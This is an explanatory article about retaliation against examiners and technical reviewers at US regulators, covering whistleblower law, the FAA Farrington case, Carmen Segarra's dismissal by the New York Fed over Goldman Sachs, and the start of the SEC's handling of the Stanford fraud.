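# Retaliation against technical staff inside regulators and its effect on technology oversight

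## Why regulators depend on technical staff, and what counts as retaliation

Regulators decide whether a bank is sound, whether a drug is safe, and whether an aircraft, a radio system or an AI model meets the rules. Agency leaders rarely see the evidence first hand, so they depend on technical staff (examiners, scientific reviewers, engineers and analysts) to read the loan files, rerun the trial statistics and inspect the hangars. Their findings are often the only detailed account of a product besides the maker's own.

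Retaliation, or reprisal, is a harmful action against an employee because of what he or she reported or refused to change. Managers can overrule a finding they dislike as part of their job, but punishing the person who made it is retaliation. The regulator can lose both the finding and the expert, and colleagues who saw what happened may decide to keep quiet, which is known as a chilling effect. In the United States, the main law against retaliation is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Congress strengthened in 2012.

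### How a finding travels

A finding usually begins as a written record by the person who investigated. A first-line supervisor signs it or sends it back. Senior managers weigh it against the company's reply and the agency's past practice, and lawyers consider whether it would survive a challenge. The agency head or voting commissioners typically receive a summary and a recommendation.

At every handover, someone can change the finding. A supervisor can soften the wording, for example by calling a violation an "area for improvement". A manager can delay the finding by asking for more evidence or by declining to pay for the trip needed to collect it. An official with decision-making power can reverse it. These changes can be legitimate, since inspectors do sometimes overstate problems and senior officials do sometimes see costs that inspectors miss. An outsider who sees only the final decision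 can't easily tell whether a change was justified.

*Farrington v. Department of Transportation* (2023) describes in unusual detail how an aviation safety inspector at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) raised her concerns. The decision came from the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), the tribunal that hears federal employees' appeals. The inspector, Kim Farrington, raised the concerns after an incident at the airline AirTran in March 2003. Inspectors normally took a disagreement to local managers and then to the regional level. Farrington first went to her supervisors, then in May sent a written report to the division manager, who was four or five levels above her and whom she had never before approached about her work. In it she complained about training at AirTran, a lack of management support and funding approval, and her inability to carry out surveillance of the airline.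 The assistant division manager replied in writing, acknowledging the safety issues and describing the steps the agency was taking. In June Farrington met the division manager and, by her own testimony, told him that nobody was addressing her findings and that flight attendants had not learned to use the tail cone exit properly.

The head of a department can also alter staff findings. Devine, Jones and colleagues describe one case in *Caught Between Conscience & Career*, a whistleblower guide from three advocacy groups. A senator asked Interior Secretary Gale Norton how oil drilling would affect caribou in an Alaskan wildlife refuge. The Fish and Wildlife Service wrote the scientific answer, and Norton sent the senator a version with substantive changes, all of which made the effects look smaller. She attributed the discrepancies to a copying error. Her spokesman said that she had relied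 on other, peer-reviewed data, but the guide traces the data to a study that was not peer-reviewed, by an academic who often worked for oil companies. One of the three groups received the leaked letters, so this is a participant's account, but the two letters could be compared directly, which isn't possible for most softened findings.

### Punishment, overruling and fair discipline

A manager who overrules a reviewer rejects her finding but leaves her with her job, her files and her standing to object next time. Retaliation is directed at the reviewer herself. Sidelining falls between the two. The manager keeps the dissenter on the payroll but reduces her influence by transferring her, excluding her from meetings or rewriting her findings. This can also be retaliation, depending on the manager's motive.

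Nearly every form of retaliation is also an ordinary management tool. For each form, the table lists its legitimate use, the signs that would suggest reprisal, and its status under the Act.

| Action | Fair use | Signs of reprisal | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Documented misconduct or poor work, with the same penalty for others | The charge surfaces only after the dissent, or colleagues keep their jobs after the same fault | Covered |
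| Poor rating | A real decline in the work | The rating drops while the work stays the same | Covered |
| Reassignment | A vacancy or reorganisation that moves others too | The dissenter alone moves, to a post with no use for the same skills | Covered |
| Exclusion from meetings or files | The decision is over, or the meeting is small for everyone | The dissenter loses a whole subject | Covered if it significantly changes duties or working conditions |
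| Monitoring or investigation | Specific evidence of a breach, or a check on all staff | It begins with the dissenter and searches for contacts with Congress or the press | Usually not covered until a further action follows |
| Criminal referral | Evidence of a crime | The conduct is minor and common in the office | The Act gives no shield against prosecution |

The legal categories come from the list of "personnel actions" in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, which also includes orders to undergo psychiatric testing and the enforcement of secrecy agreements. Devine and colleagues describe several tactics that are harder to fit into a list: impossible assignments that set a person up to fail, social isolation, and hints that the employee has a problem the agency is not free to discuss.

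The federal appeals court that hears most of these disputes held in 2020 that an investigation is not in itself a personnel action. An employee can still recover the costs of a retaliatory investigation if the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board orders a remedy for something that followed from it. The Board's *Opinion and Order* in the appeal of Janie Young shows how an employee can challenge an investigation indirectly. It applied the Board's test for claims that a misconduct report, or the investigation it set off, was retaliatory, and ordered correction of a 15-day suspension. The Board cannot review the loss of a security clearance, which matters to anyone whose technical work is classified.

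### The Whistleblower Protection Act, step by step

An employee must first hold a covered post. The Act covers most civil servants in executive agencies but excludes the main intelligence agencies and "policy-determining" posts. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) analyses a 2026 employment rule that could widen the exclusion for policy-determining posts.

A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids punishment. The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of a broken law or regulation, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement, gross waste of public money, or a danger to the public's health or safety that is both substantial and specific. The belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew what the employee knew or could readily find out could reasonably conclude the same, even if it turns out to be wrong.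 According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), the report may go to a supervisor, Congress or a newspaper, unless a statute specifically forbids its release or an executive order keeps it secret for reasons of defence or foreign affairs.

Mere disagreement over policy does not qualify. The statute excludes communications about decisions that lawfully exercise discretion, unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication reveals one of the listed wrongs. This exclusion is reasonable because regulators constantly choose between defensible options, and if every overruled memo could support a legal claim, an employment tribunal would end up deciding matters such as drug approvals. But it is often unclear whether a technical warning, such as "This product is riskier than we admit", is a difference of judgement or a report of danger.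 The Board decides by considering how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. Since 2012 the Act has also covered reports of efforts to distort or suppress research or technical information. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Federal Scientist Whistleblowing* notes that the censorship must itself amount to, or cause, one of the listed wrongs, so a breach of an agency's own scientific integrity policy may not be enough.

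Regulators' staff mostly report on private companies, and it is not settled how far the Act covers disclosures of private wrongdoing. In 2019 the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), the agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees, took up the case of a Treasury bank examiner named Considine. An administrative judge had declined to consider some of her disclosures because they concerned a bank's conduct and not the government's. In *OSC Urges MSPB to Protect Federal Employee Whistleblowers Who Disclose Non-Governmental Wrongdoing* (2019), OSC argued that the Act's text protects disclosures of private and government wrongdoing equally. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Cathy Covington v. Department of the Interior* (2023) cites a 2001 Board ruling that allows protection where the agency oversees the outside body, and a 2015 appeals court decision that refused it for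 purely private wrongdoing. An examiner's report on a supervised bank looks closer to the 2001 case, but protection is not certain.

The second complication is the employee's job. Employees whose principal function is "to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing" must also prove that the manager acted with a retaliatory motive if they made the disclosure in the normal course of their duties. The odd result is that the people a regulator pays to find violations have a harder case to make when they report them. Farrington lost on this ground at the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which held that all four of her disclosures, two to the division manager and two to federal accident investigators, were part of her normal work and that she had not proved reprisal. Her lawyer, Thomas Devine, told the appeals court that Congress had a "narrow group of employees" in mind, according to Fed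 Circuit Blog's *Argument Preview / Panel Activity* (2025). The court affirmed without giving reasons. In her petition to the Supreme Court, *Farrington v. Department of Transportation* (2025), she challenged both that practice and the reading of "normal".

All other employees need only show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the personnel action, meaning that it affected the outcome in any way, alone or with other causes. They can do this with circumstantial evidence that the manager knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to see a connection.

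The burden then moves to the agency, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This higher standard requires evidence that gives the judge "a firm belief" that the agency's claim is true. The Board considers the strength of the agency's stated reasons, any motive the officials involved had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle.

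One court has described the process for bringing a retaliation claim as a "procedural obstacle course". Most claims begin at the OSC, which has 240 days to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that retaliation occurred. If there are, it can ask the agency to take corrective action and, if the agency does not, petition the MSPB. Many cases settle. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Obtains $90K in Damages for Whistleblower* (2020) announced a settlement with the FAA for an inspector who had disclosed that flight safety inspectors were unqualified. If the OSC closes a complaint or leaves it unresolved for 120 days, the employee can go to the MSPB without the OSC. A dismissed employee can go there directly. The MSPB can order reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal fees, and its decisions can be appealed to the federal courts.

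The OSC separately receives the underlying warnings. If it finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, the head of the agency must investigate and report back, normally within 60 days. The agency therefore investigates itself, although the OSC reviews the report and sends it to the President and Congress.

Inspectors general, who audit and investigate an agency from inside it with some independence from its head, can look into both the warning and the reprisal, but they have little power to remedy the reprisal. According to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Whistleblower Rights and Protections*, that inspector general reports findings and recommendations to management and cannot seek corrective action for the employee. The same page shows that protections vary even among financial regulators. Staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can use the OSC. Federal Reserve Board employees can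 complain to the inspector general or sue in a federal district court. Employees of the regional Reserve Banks have a lawsuit as their main federal remedy, with a two-year deadline.

### An invented example

Suppose an engineer called Ortiz reviews braking software for a federal rail regulator. A manufacturer's application leaves out three failed tests, although a regulation requires applicants to submit every test. On 2 March Ortiz emails the manager that approval would break the regulation and that the failures could send trains past stop signals. A week later the manager overrules Ortiz and approves the software, and Ortiz has no claim over that decision. On 4 May the manager transfers Ortiz, on the same pay, to an office that archives old permits.

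Ortiz's email named a regulation and a danger. If it had said only that the agency should set a stricter failure rate, it would have been a policy disagreement and the claim would fail. The email also concerned what the agency itself was about to do, which reduces the doubt over private wrongdoing. It does not matter if the three failures turn out to have been caused by a faulty test rig, as long as Ortiz's belief was reasonable at the time.

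The agency's lawyers would probably argue next that finding violations is Ortiz's principal function, and that Ortiz must therefore prove a retaliatory motive. A reviewer of applications has a stronger answer to this than a field inspector does. If Ortiz wins the point, the rest of the opening case is easy, because a reassignment is on the statutory list, the manager had read the email, and nine weeks is a short gap.

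Now the agency must justify the transfer. If it can produce a January staffing plan naming Ortiz among six engineers due to move, and the other five also moved, it will probably win, even if the manager was furious about the email. If the plan dates from April and only Ortiz moved, it will probably lose. Because the transfer did not cut Ortiz's pay, the complaint must go through the OSC before the Board can hear it. A second *Opinion and Order* of the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, in the appeal of Aimee Karnes, describes how an administrative judge applied these steps to a real reassignment and found that the agency had not met its burden.

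Even if Ortiz wins and gets the old job back, the software remains approved, and no one in the employment case has had to decide whether the brakes work.

### What the published cases leave out

Publicly known cases like these leave out staff who noticed a problem and said nothing. Senator Carl Levin, the Act's sponsor, cited surveys from 1980 and 1983 in which 70 per cent of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. The share who blamed fear of reprisal rose from 20 to 37 per cent between the two surveys, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those figures predate the Act, but Devine and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which about 30 per cent of government employees still feared retaliation. A U.S. Senate report observed that in a vast bureaucracy "it is not difficult to conceal wrongdoing" when nobody finds the courage to speak. The U.S. Merit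 Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* concludes that agencies can influence whether their employees report wrongdoing. An agency may therefore have no known cases because it is well managed or because its staff are afraid to report.

Unfounded claims also get little study. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of employees who file retaliation claims win, but the losing claims include both baseless complaints and true ones that failed to meet a legal requirement. Advocacy groups and journalists pick the strong stories. The official record is also skewed, because the U.S. Code requires the OSC to publish the matters it refers to agency heads but not the retaliation complaints it closes.

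The agency's side is often missing because privacy law restricts what managers can disclose about an employee's record. Whistleblowers' advocates complain that agencies exploit this restriction to insinuate things they never have to prove, and no doubt some do. But it also limits what an honest manager can say to justify a well-founded dismissal, and the public then hears a detailed account only from the employee.

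Devine and colleagues quote a 2018 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that whistleblowers at the Department of Veterans Affairs were ten times as likely as their colleagues to face discipline within a year of reporting misconduct. Some employees who expect discipline may file a disclosure first, which is unlikely to explain all of a gap that large, but the ratio alone doesn't show how many did so. Published cases can show how retaliation works, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

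Each case also raises three questions that need separate evidence: whether the agency retaliated, whether the dissenter was right, and whether oversight suffered. Evidence on retaliation can come from the timing of events, the treatment of colleagues and the agency's internal documents. Whether the dissenter was right depends on what later emerged about the bank, drug or device, which an employment tribunal may never examine. Harm to oversight is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing what the regulator did with what it would have done had it listened. In Farrington's case, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board decided only the retaliation question, and under the heavier burden. It found no proof of reprisal, assumed for the sake of argument that her disclosures were valid, and did not need to ask what happened to the FAA's inspections of AirTran.

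## The New York Fed examiner who faulted Goldman Sachs, 2011 to 2014

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of twelve regional banks in the US central banking system, supervises several of the country's largest financial firms. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former investment banker, to investigate why the bank had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Dudley gave Beim a team of eight senior staff and permission to question anyone, but the results were to stay secret.

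In a 27-page report that the investigative news outlet ProPublica later described, Beim found that examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting their superiors, and that managers settled findings by consensus after several layers of vetting. He wrote that the search for consensus could result in "a whittling down of issues or a smoothing of exam findings". Under such a system, findings can be softened before they reach the bank without anyone ordering an examiner to drop them, because each person who has to agree can ask for milder wording.

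Beim also found excessive deference to the banks. One supervisor told his team that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". He meant regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Senior officers asked Beim to take the remark out, and he refused. He noticed that staff had often seen risks building before 2008 and given long presentations about them, but that the meetings ended without anyone proposing a next step.

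Beim advised the New York Fed to hire people who would challenge the prevailing view, even if some were "disruptive personalities", and to rate employees each year on their willingness to contradict the boss. Dudley thanked him and did not discuss the report with him again for five years. Almost nobody noticed when the commission investigating the crisis released the report in 2011 among hundreds of other documents.

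### An examiner inside Goldman Sachs

Congress gave the Federal Reserve more power over large banks in 2010, and the New York Fed began stationing specialist examiners inside them. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, started on 31 October 2011 and was assigned to Goldman Sachs. Her manager, Johnathon Kim, ran the team of legal and compliance specialists. She also answered to Michael Silva, the senior New York Fed official at Goldman, and his deputy, Michael Koh. Silva had spent about 20 years at the New York Fed and had helped Beim with his inquiry, but he had never been an examiner.

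Segarra's main task was to find out whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest as of 1 November 2011. Investment banks face such conflicts constantly, because they advise companies while owning stakes in others. In one deal she examined, Goldman advised the energy company El Paso on its $23 billion sale to Kinder Morgan while holding a $4 billion stake in Kinder Morgan. Goldman's lead banker for El Paso had about $340,000 of his own money invested in Kinder Morgan. A Delaware judge sharply criticised Goldman's handling of the matter.

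Kim told Segarra to measure Goldman against SR 08-08, a 2008 Federal Reserve letter that says large banking organisations should have firm-wide programmes for managing compliance risk. In a 2009 review, the Federal Reserve Board, the system's governing body in Washington, had faulted the New York Fed for not doing enough to check that banks followed the letter.

The evidence came mostly from Goldman. ProPublica, which first reported the case in October 2013, drew on Segarra's minutes of a meeting in which a Goldman executive said of the firm's conflicts rules that "there is no one policy per se". Goldman took months to supply the documents she asked for. They showed that two of Goldman's six divisions had adopted conflicts policies only in December 2011, after the date in her instructions, and that the investment management division was still writing one. According to Segarra's notes, Silva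 was alarmed in December that clients might leave Goldman if they learned how badly it managed conflicts.

On 21 March 2012 Segarra presented her conclusion to the compliance examiners for other large banks, with Kim in the room. Segarra and a second examiner who was there said the group agreed with her. A summary sheet recommended lowering Goldman's mark for policies and procedures from "satisfactory" to "fair", but the decision belonged to the examiners' superiors. Segarra said she took the finding to Silva and Koh a week later and neither objected.

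Segarra gathered more evidence on 25 April, when she secretly recorded a meeting between regulators from several agencies and Goldman's executives. She said Silva had told her beforehand not to ask about the El Paso deal, but officials from the Securities and Exchange Commission raised it. Goldman's head of conflicts, Gwen Libstag, confirmed that the firm gave its bankers no definition of a conflict. She said deals varied so much that Goldman preferred bankers to refer possible conflicts to her group, where senior people would judge them case by case. A bank could defend that approach, but it is hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve's letter, which called for a framework to identify, measure, monitor and report such risks across the whole organisation.

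### The request and the dismissal

In May the New York Fed's Goldman team met to plan its annual assessment while Segarra was off sick. Silva said he was thinking of telling Goldman that it had no conflicts policy. A colleague replied that it had one, in the code of conduct on its website. Segarra heard that Silva was changing his position and emailed her bosses to restate her finding. Kim accused her of trying to "front-run the supervisory process". Silva wrote that her repeated statements that Goldman had no policy at all were "debatable at best, or alternatively, plainly incorrect".

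The code of conduct's section on conflicts dealt with employees' personal interests. It did not cover conflicts arising from the firm's deals or mention Libstag's group, which was supposed to resolve those conflicts. ProPublica showed the code to two compliance experts who had worked as bank examiners, and both said it would not count as a firm-wide policy under the Federal Reserve's guidance. In a later article, ProPublica compared the code with the policy of Morgan Stanley, the bank the New York Fed normally paired with Goldman. Morgan Stanley's policy applied to all employees, defined a conflict, set out responsibilities and gave 20 examples.

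On 15 May Silva and Koh met Segarra in Silva's office and asked her to change the finding. She recorded this meeting as well. Silva told her that she had to "come off the view" that Goldman had no policy of any kind. He asked why they couldn't say that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and had to improve it dramatically. Segarra would not change her conclusion herself, but she offered to go through her evidence with anyone and said that senior officials were free to change the conclusion once she had submitted it. Eight days later Silva called her into a conference room and dismissed her, less than seven months after she had started. He said the New York Fed no longer trusted her not to put her own judgement ahead of her colleagues'.

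### What 46 hours of recordings can settle

Segarra had bought a small recorder because she expected a dispute over what people had said. She taped about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and in September 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published a selection. The tapes show that Silva pressed her to change a finding and that he dismissed her soon after she refused. They also show that she was pressed to defer to consensus. In February 2012 Kim told her that she was good at spotting problems but used the word "definitely" too often, and that to use it she should have "a consensus view of definitely, not only your own". Beim had urged managers to encourage examiners to voice their own views.

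Other parts of the tapes support the New York Fed's case. Segarra sometimes interrupted people, including her bosses, and could be blunt. Three months before the argument over the finding, Kim told her that colleagues had complained about her "sharper elbows". When Segarra asked whether he was talking about firing her, he answered that he didn't want "to even get there". So the managers did not invent their dissatisfaction in May. A former colleague called her direct questions a breath of fresh air, and three people who had worked with her at other firms praised her conduct. But a manager can fairly expect an examiner to get on with the team.

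The two explanations for her dismissal are difficult to separate because so many of the complaints about her manner concerned how firmly she stated her conclusions. Shouting at colleagues is a conduct problem, but an examiner who says "definitely" when she has hundreds of pages of documents to support her may be right. On the day of the dismissal, Silva spoke about her judgement, just after she had refused to give way on this one finding. This is strong circumstantial evidence of a link, but it does not prove that the managers would have kept her if she had agreed to the softer wording.

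The recordings also cast some doubt on the idea that Silva was protecting Goldman. In January 2012 he was angry about a deal in which Goldman took temporary ownership of shares belonging to the Spanish bank Santander, for a fee he put at $40 million. The deal helped Santander meet a European capital requirement early, and Silva called it "legal but shady". He told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in". The team then considered sending Goldman a letter that expressed concern but required nothing. One examiner worried that too many questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing future deals, although the law requires banks to give the New York Fed the information it asks for. When Segarra suggested that Goldman might have skipped money-laundering checks, which could have justified something stronger than a letter, the group moved on. It's unclear whether anyone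 sent the letter.

Silva brought up this defeat in the May meeting. He said he had insisted that the Santander deal was fraudulent and that, as a result, "I didn't get taken seriously". Now, he said, he was going to "lose this entire case" because of Segarra's fixation on whether a policy existed. He told her that the New York Fed's lawyers had determined that Goldman did have one. On this evidence, Silva wanted Goldman to improve and thought that a claim of "no policy" would turn those lawyers against the effort. His tactical judgement may have been sensible, but it also illustrates Beim's point, since Silva wanted the examiner herself to soften her finding to match what the lawyers had decided.

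Segarra has no evidence that Goldman had any part in her dismissal, as ProPublica acknowledged. Like other secret recordings, hers are limited as evidence because she chose when to record and only she knew she was recording.

### The New York Fed's account

The New York Fed said in 2014 that it had dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds" and not because she had raised concerns about any institution. It said staff had several ways to take a disagreement further, and it rejected any criticism of the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said it had long taken a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and pointed to Silva's email as proof that Segarra had been wrong. Goldman also said she had applied for jobs there three times without success. Segarra remembered four applications, and said she had applied to most of the big banks over the years.

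The officials said little. Silva declined to comment through his lawyer, citing the lawsuit and the rule against disclosing confidential supervisory information. The New York Fed cited the same rule when it asked the court for an emergency order removing parts of her complaint from public view. The rule helps protect banks, since news that a regulator is worried about a bank can start a run on it. But it also gives a regulator in a dispute like this one control over most of the evidence about whether its examiner was right.

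Dudley gave the fullest reply on 21 November 2014, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing published as *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015). He said that the New York Fed had "fully vetted" the issue rather than suppressed it, and that both the senior supervisors and the Operating Committee, a group of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve System, had concluded that Goldman did have a conflicts policy. By his account, Silva wanted to move the discussion from whether a policy existed to whether it was any good, but Segarra refused. Dudley said he wanted examiners to speak up, but that their views had to be "fact-based". He also said that the public had heard about ten minutes of the 46 hours of tapes, and that he had not had access to the rest.

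He also defended the decision on Santander. The legal department had found the deal lawful, the Bank of Spain had no objection, and the parties had disclosed it publicly. The New York Fed had concluded that the deal did not threaten Goldman's reputation seriously enough to endanger the bank, but it had made Goldman correct any impression that the regulator had approved the transaction.

Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, took no position on Segarra's case but asked whether a regulator should have an arbitrary power to stop a bank from doing something lawful. His worry is reasonable, because an examiner's strong opinion is not enough to justify an order to a private company. The lawyers who restrained Silva may have shared that worry.

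A vetting committee is in principle a good answer to the charge of capture, because it includes officials from other regions who have no daily relationship with Goldman, and it can compare Goldman with its competitors. Its value here depends on what the committee saw and when. ProPublica reported that Segarra never appeared before it, and a spokesman would not say whether its members had reviewed her evidence. The Federal Reserve would not say when the finding was rejected. If the committee decided before 15 May, Silva was passing on a ruling that Segarra should have accepted, but if it decided later, he was trying to change the finding before the committee could read it. His remark about losing the case suggests that the committee had not yet ruled, although the lawyers had taken a position.

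Even if the committee was properly informed, that would explain only why the Federal Reserve overruled Segarra, which she had already said she would accept. The Fed could have overruled her without having her sign a conclusion she thought false and without dismissing her.

Beim, who testified after Dudley, said that the recordings illustrated "in technicolor" the problems his report had described. He doubted that another committee would solve them, and thought the New York Fed needed more independent thinkers, not "more vetting". He wanted Congress to bar regulators from working for any bank for three years after leaving, because the hope of a better-paid job must affect how they treat the banks. Michel objected that a long ban would create an entrenched bureaucracy with little knowledge of the industry.

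One witness, Robert Hockett, was a Cornell law professor who had spent time at the New York Fed as an outside thinker. He said he had never felt pressure to conform there, and the bank had even published his plan for mortgage relief, which the financial industry hated. But several friends in the system had told him stories much like Segarra's. A senior official would ask for a report, then send it back with a request to tone down conclusions critical of a bank or the Federal Reserve itself. These stories are second-hand and anonymous, but they suggest that an institution can welcome dissent from a visiting professor and still discourage it in the employees who examine banks.

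### Why the lawsuit failed

Segarra sued the New York Fed, Silva, Koh and Kim in October 2013. Because she worked for a regional Reserve Bank, she relied on a separate whistleblower statute for banking agencies, which forbids punishing an employee for providing information about a possible violation of "any law or regulation". The statute's other categories of protected information match those in the Whistleblower Protection Act, but her case depended on the category for violations of law or regulation.

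The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case at the outset. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. In April 2014, Judge Ronnie Abrams of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled that they would not. Segarra claimed that the New York Fed had fired her for finding that Goldman did not comply with SR 08-08, but the judge held that SR 08-08 was neither a law nor a regulation.

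Abrams applied three tests to decide whether the letter was a binding rule. A binding rule normally creates obligations, but the letter set out what banks "should" do, never what they "must" do. An agency normally has to publish a binding rule in draft and invite comments, which the Federal Reserve had not done. Binding rules also appear in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the letter did not. Segarra replied that the New York Fed had enforced the letter through formal agreements with banks, but Abrams read the agreements and found the letter described as "guidance" in each one.

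She acknowledged that there might be policy reasons to read the statute more broadly, since it exists to protect examiners. But Congress had named "guidance" and "interpretations" in other banking statutes when it wanted to cover them. A broader reading would also leave it unclear, for example, whether the law protected an employee who reported that a bank had ignored a governor's speech.

Segarra also argued that the New York Fed had punished her for refusing to change her findings. Abrams held that the statute protects people who provide information, not those who refuse to alter it. A request to change a finding could still be evidence that an employer acted because of a protected disclosure, but it gave Segarra no claim on its own. This may be the most important part of the ruling for technical staff, because managers who want a weaker finding will usually ask its author to rewrite it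 before it goes any further.

At the oral hearing, Segarra's lawyer argued that she had also reported breaches of actual laws. The complaint listed more than 15 legal provisions that Goldman had allegedly violated, but it did not say that she had lost her job for reporting them, and the proposed new version did not fix this. A better-drafted complaint might have got further, but it would have needed facts connecting those reports to her dismissal. The judge also noted that the Constitution's protection of free speech does not cover what government employees say as part of their official duties.

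The day before the hearing, Abrams told both sides she had just learned that her husband, a lawyer, was advising Goldman. She offered to step aside or postpone the hearing, but Segarra's lawyer declined twice. At the hearing, Abrams questioned the claim closely. A week later, Segarra's lawyer asked for more details about the husband's work. Abrams refused, saying the timing suggested an attempt to shop for a different judge.

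The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in September 2015. Its opinion, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015), dealt only with the three supervisors, whom the statute did not allow her to sue. The court called her attempt to bring them within the statute "frankly quite silly". In a few sentences of a companion order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), it agreed that she had not stated a valid claim against the New York Fed itself, which was her main claim, and did not discuss the reasoning further.

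Neither court decided why the New York Fed had dismissed Segarra. Abrams also said she took no view on whether Goldman had complied with the letter. The New York Fed therefore never had to prove that it dismissed Segarra for her performance, and she never got to question Silva under oath at a trial.

The ruling left a gap in examiners' protection, because much of their work lies outside binding rules. Dudley agreed at the Senate hearing that a legal activity could threaten a bank's safety. Supervisors are supposed to catch such activity using guidance like SR 08-08, the letter on which Kim had told Segarra to base her examination. When she reported that Goldman fell short of it, the New York Fed argued successfully that the statute did not protect her report. An examiner in the same position today should name the relevant regulation in writing, if there is one.

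### Supervision after Segarra

Goldman announced new limits on its bankers' personal investments in September 2014, but would not say whether the El Paso deal had prompted them. At the Senate hearing, Dudley listed reforms the New York Fed had made since Beim's report, such as moving senior staff to the largest banks, hiring more risk specialists and making willingness to speak up a factor in annual reviews. Many of these were already under way when Segarra worked there. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him to invite Beim back to check the results, and he said he would think about it.

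The Federal Reserve Board also ordered two reviews, one internal and one by its inspector general, of whether examiners' dissenting views reached senior decision-makers. The inspector general reported in November 2016 that employees' willingness to share their views varied between Reserve Banks and between supervision teams at the same bank. Managers' behaviour accounted for much of the variation. This finding fits both Segarra's and Hockett's accounts better than uniform fear across the institution would.

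Federal Reserve examiners identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in March 2023 but did not make it fix them in time, according to a Federal Reserve Board review led by Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised it, so the New York Fed's closeness to Wall Street does not explain this failure of supervision. Barr's review described the approach as too deliberative, with supervisors continuing to gather evidence in a "consensus-driven environment". Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required it.

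This is close to what Beim described 14 years earlier. Barr was examining his own institution and partly blamed policies from before his tenure, so his explanation of the causes is open to dispute. He did not report that anyone had punished a dissenting examiner. The delay at Silicon Valley Bank suggests that a habit of consensus can weaken supervision even without retaliation, and that protecting people like Segarra would solve only part of the problem.

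In June 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to stop considering reputational risk, one of the grounds on which the New York Fed had assessed the Santander deal. That autumn its supervision division told them to focus on material financial risks and not to give excessive attention to procedures and documentation that don't pose them. Defenders of these changes can point to Silicon Valley Bank, where a long list of findings did not prevent a collapse caused by interest-rate losses and a run on deposits. But an examiner who found today that a large bank had no firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy would first have to show that the gap posed a material financial risk, which is hard to do before a conflict has cost the bank any money.

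## The SEC examiners who suspected the Stanford fraud, 1997 to 2010

Between 1997 and 2004, examiners at the Fort Worth office of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) inspected Robert Allen Stanford's Houston firm four times. Each time they concluded that he was probably running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones, or something like it. The office's enforcement lawyers largely agreed with them, unlike the New York Fed, which maintained that Segarra was wrong about Goldman. The lawyers still took no effective action for years, and the SEC did not sue Stanford until February 2009. A federal jury convicted him in 2012 and he was sentenced to 110 years, according to Ponzitracker's *SEC Charges Stanford Executives With Securities Violations*.

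The main account of those years is the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of the SEC's Response to Concerns* (2010). Its investigators questioned the people involved and searched about 2.7 million emails, so much of the report is based on what staff wrote before the collapse.

SEC examiners inspect registered firms and write up what they find. Enforcement lawyers decide whether to investigate, and they need a formal order from the commissioners before they can demand documents by subpoena. An examiner who suspects fraud can refer it to the enforcement lawyers but cannot make them investigate.

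### What the examiners calculated

In August 1997 Julie Preuitt, a new first-line supervisor, was reading firms' annual filings to choose which ones to examine. Stanford Group Company had made millions of dollars in its first two years by selling certificates of deposit (CDs), or fixed-term savings deposits, from Stanford's own bank in Antigua. Preuitt recalled in her testimony to Congress, *The Stanford Ponzi Scheme* (2011), that a broker at the time typically earned $50 to $100 for selling a CD.

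Preuitt sent an experienced examiner to Houston for six days. He found that the bank paid depositors between 7.25 and 10 per cent a year, and paid the Houston firm another 3.75 per cent a year on every deposit it had referred. The bank had to earn between 11 and 13.75 per cent just to cover these payments, yet it advertised a conservative portfolio. Stanford had also put $19 million in cash into the firm in 1996, and the bank had lent him and another of his companies $19.03 million. His companies' general counsel said the cash was Stanford's own. The examiners suspected it was depositors' money, and they entered "Possible Ponzi scheme" in the SEC's tracking system. When Mary Lou Felsman, the head of examinations, retired a few months later, she told Preuitt to keep an eye on Stanford because "some day it's going to blow up".

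A separate team examined the firm as an investment adviser in 1998 and again in 2002. It asked what the firm knew about the bank's investments and received "virtually nothing". An adviser owes its clients a duty of care, so recommending a product without knowing what investments backed it could be fraud under section 206 of the Investment Advisers Act, regardless of what had happened to the money in Antigua.

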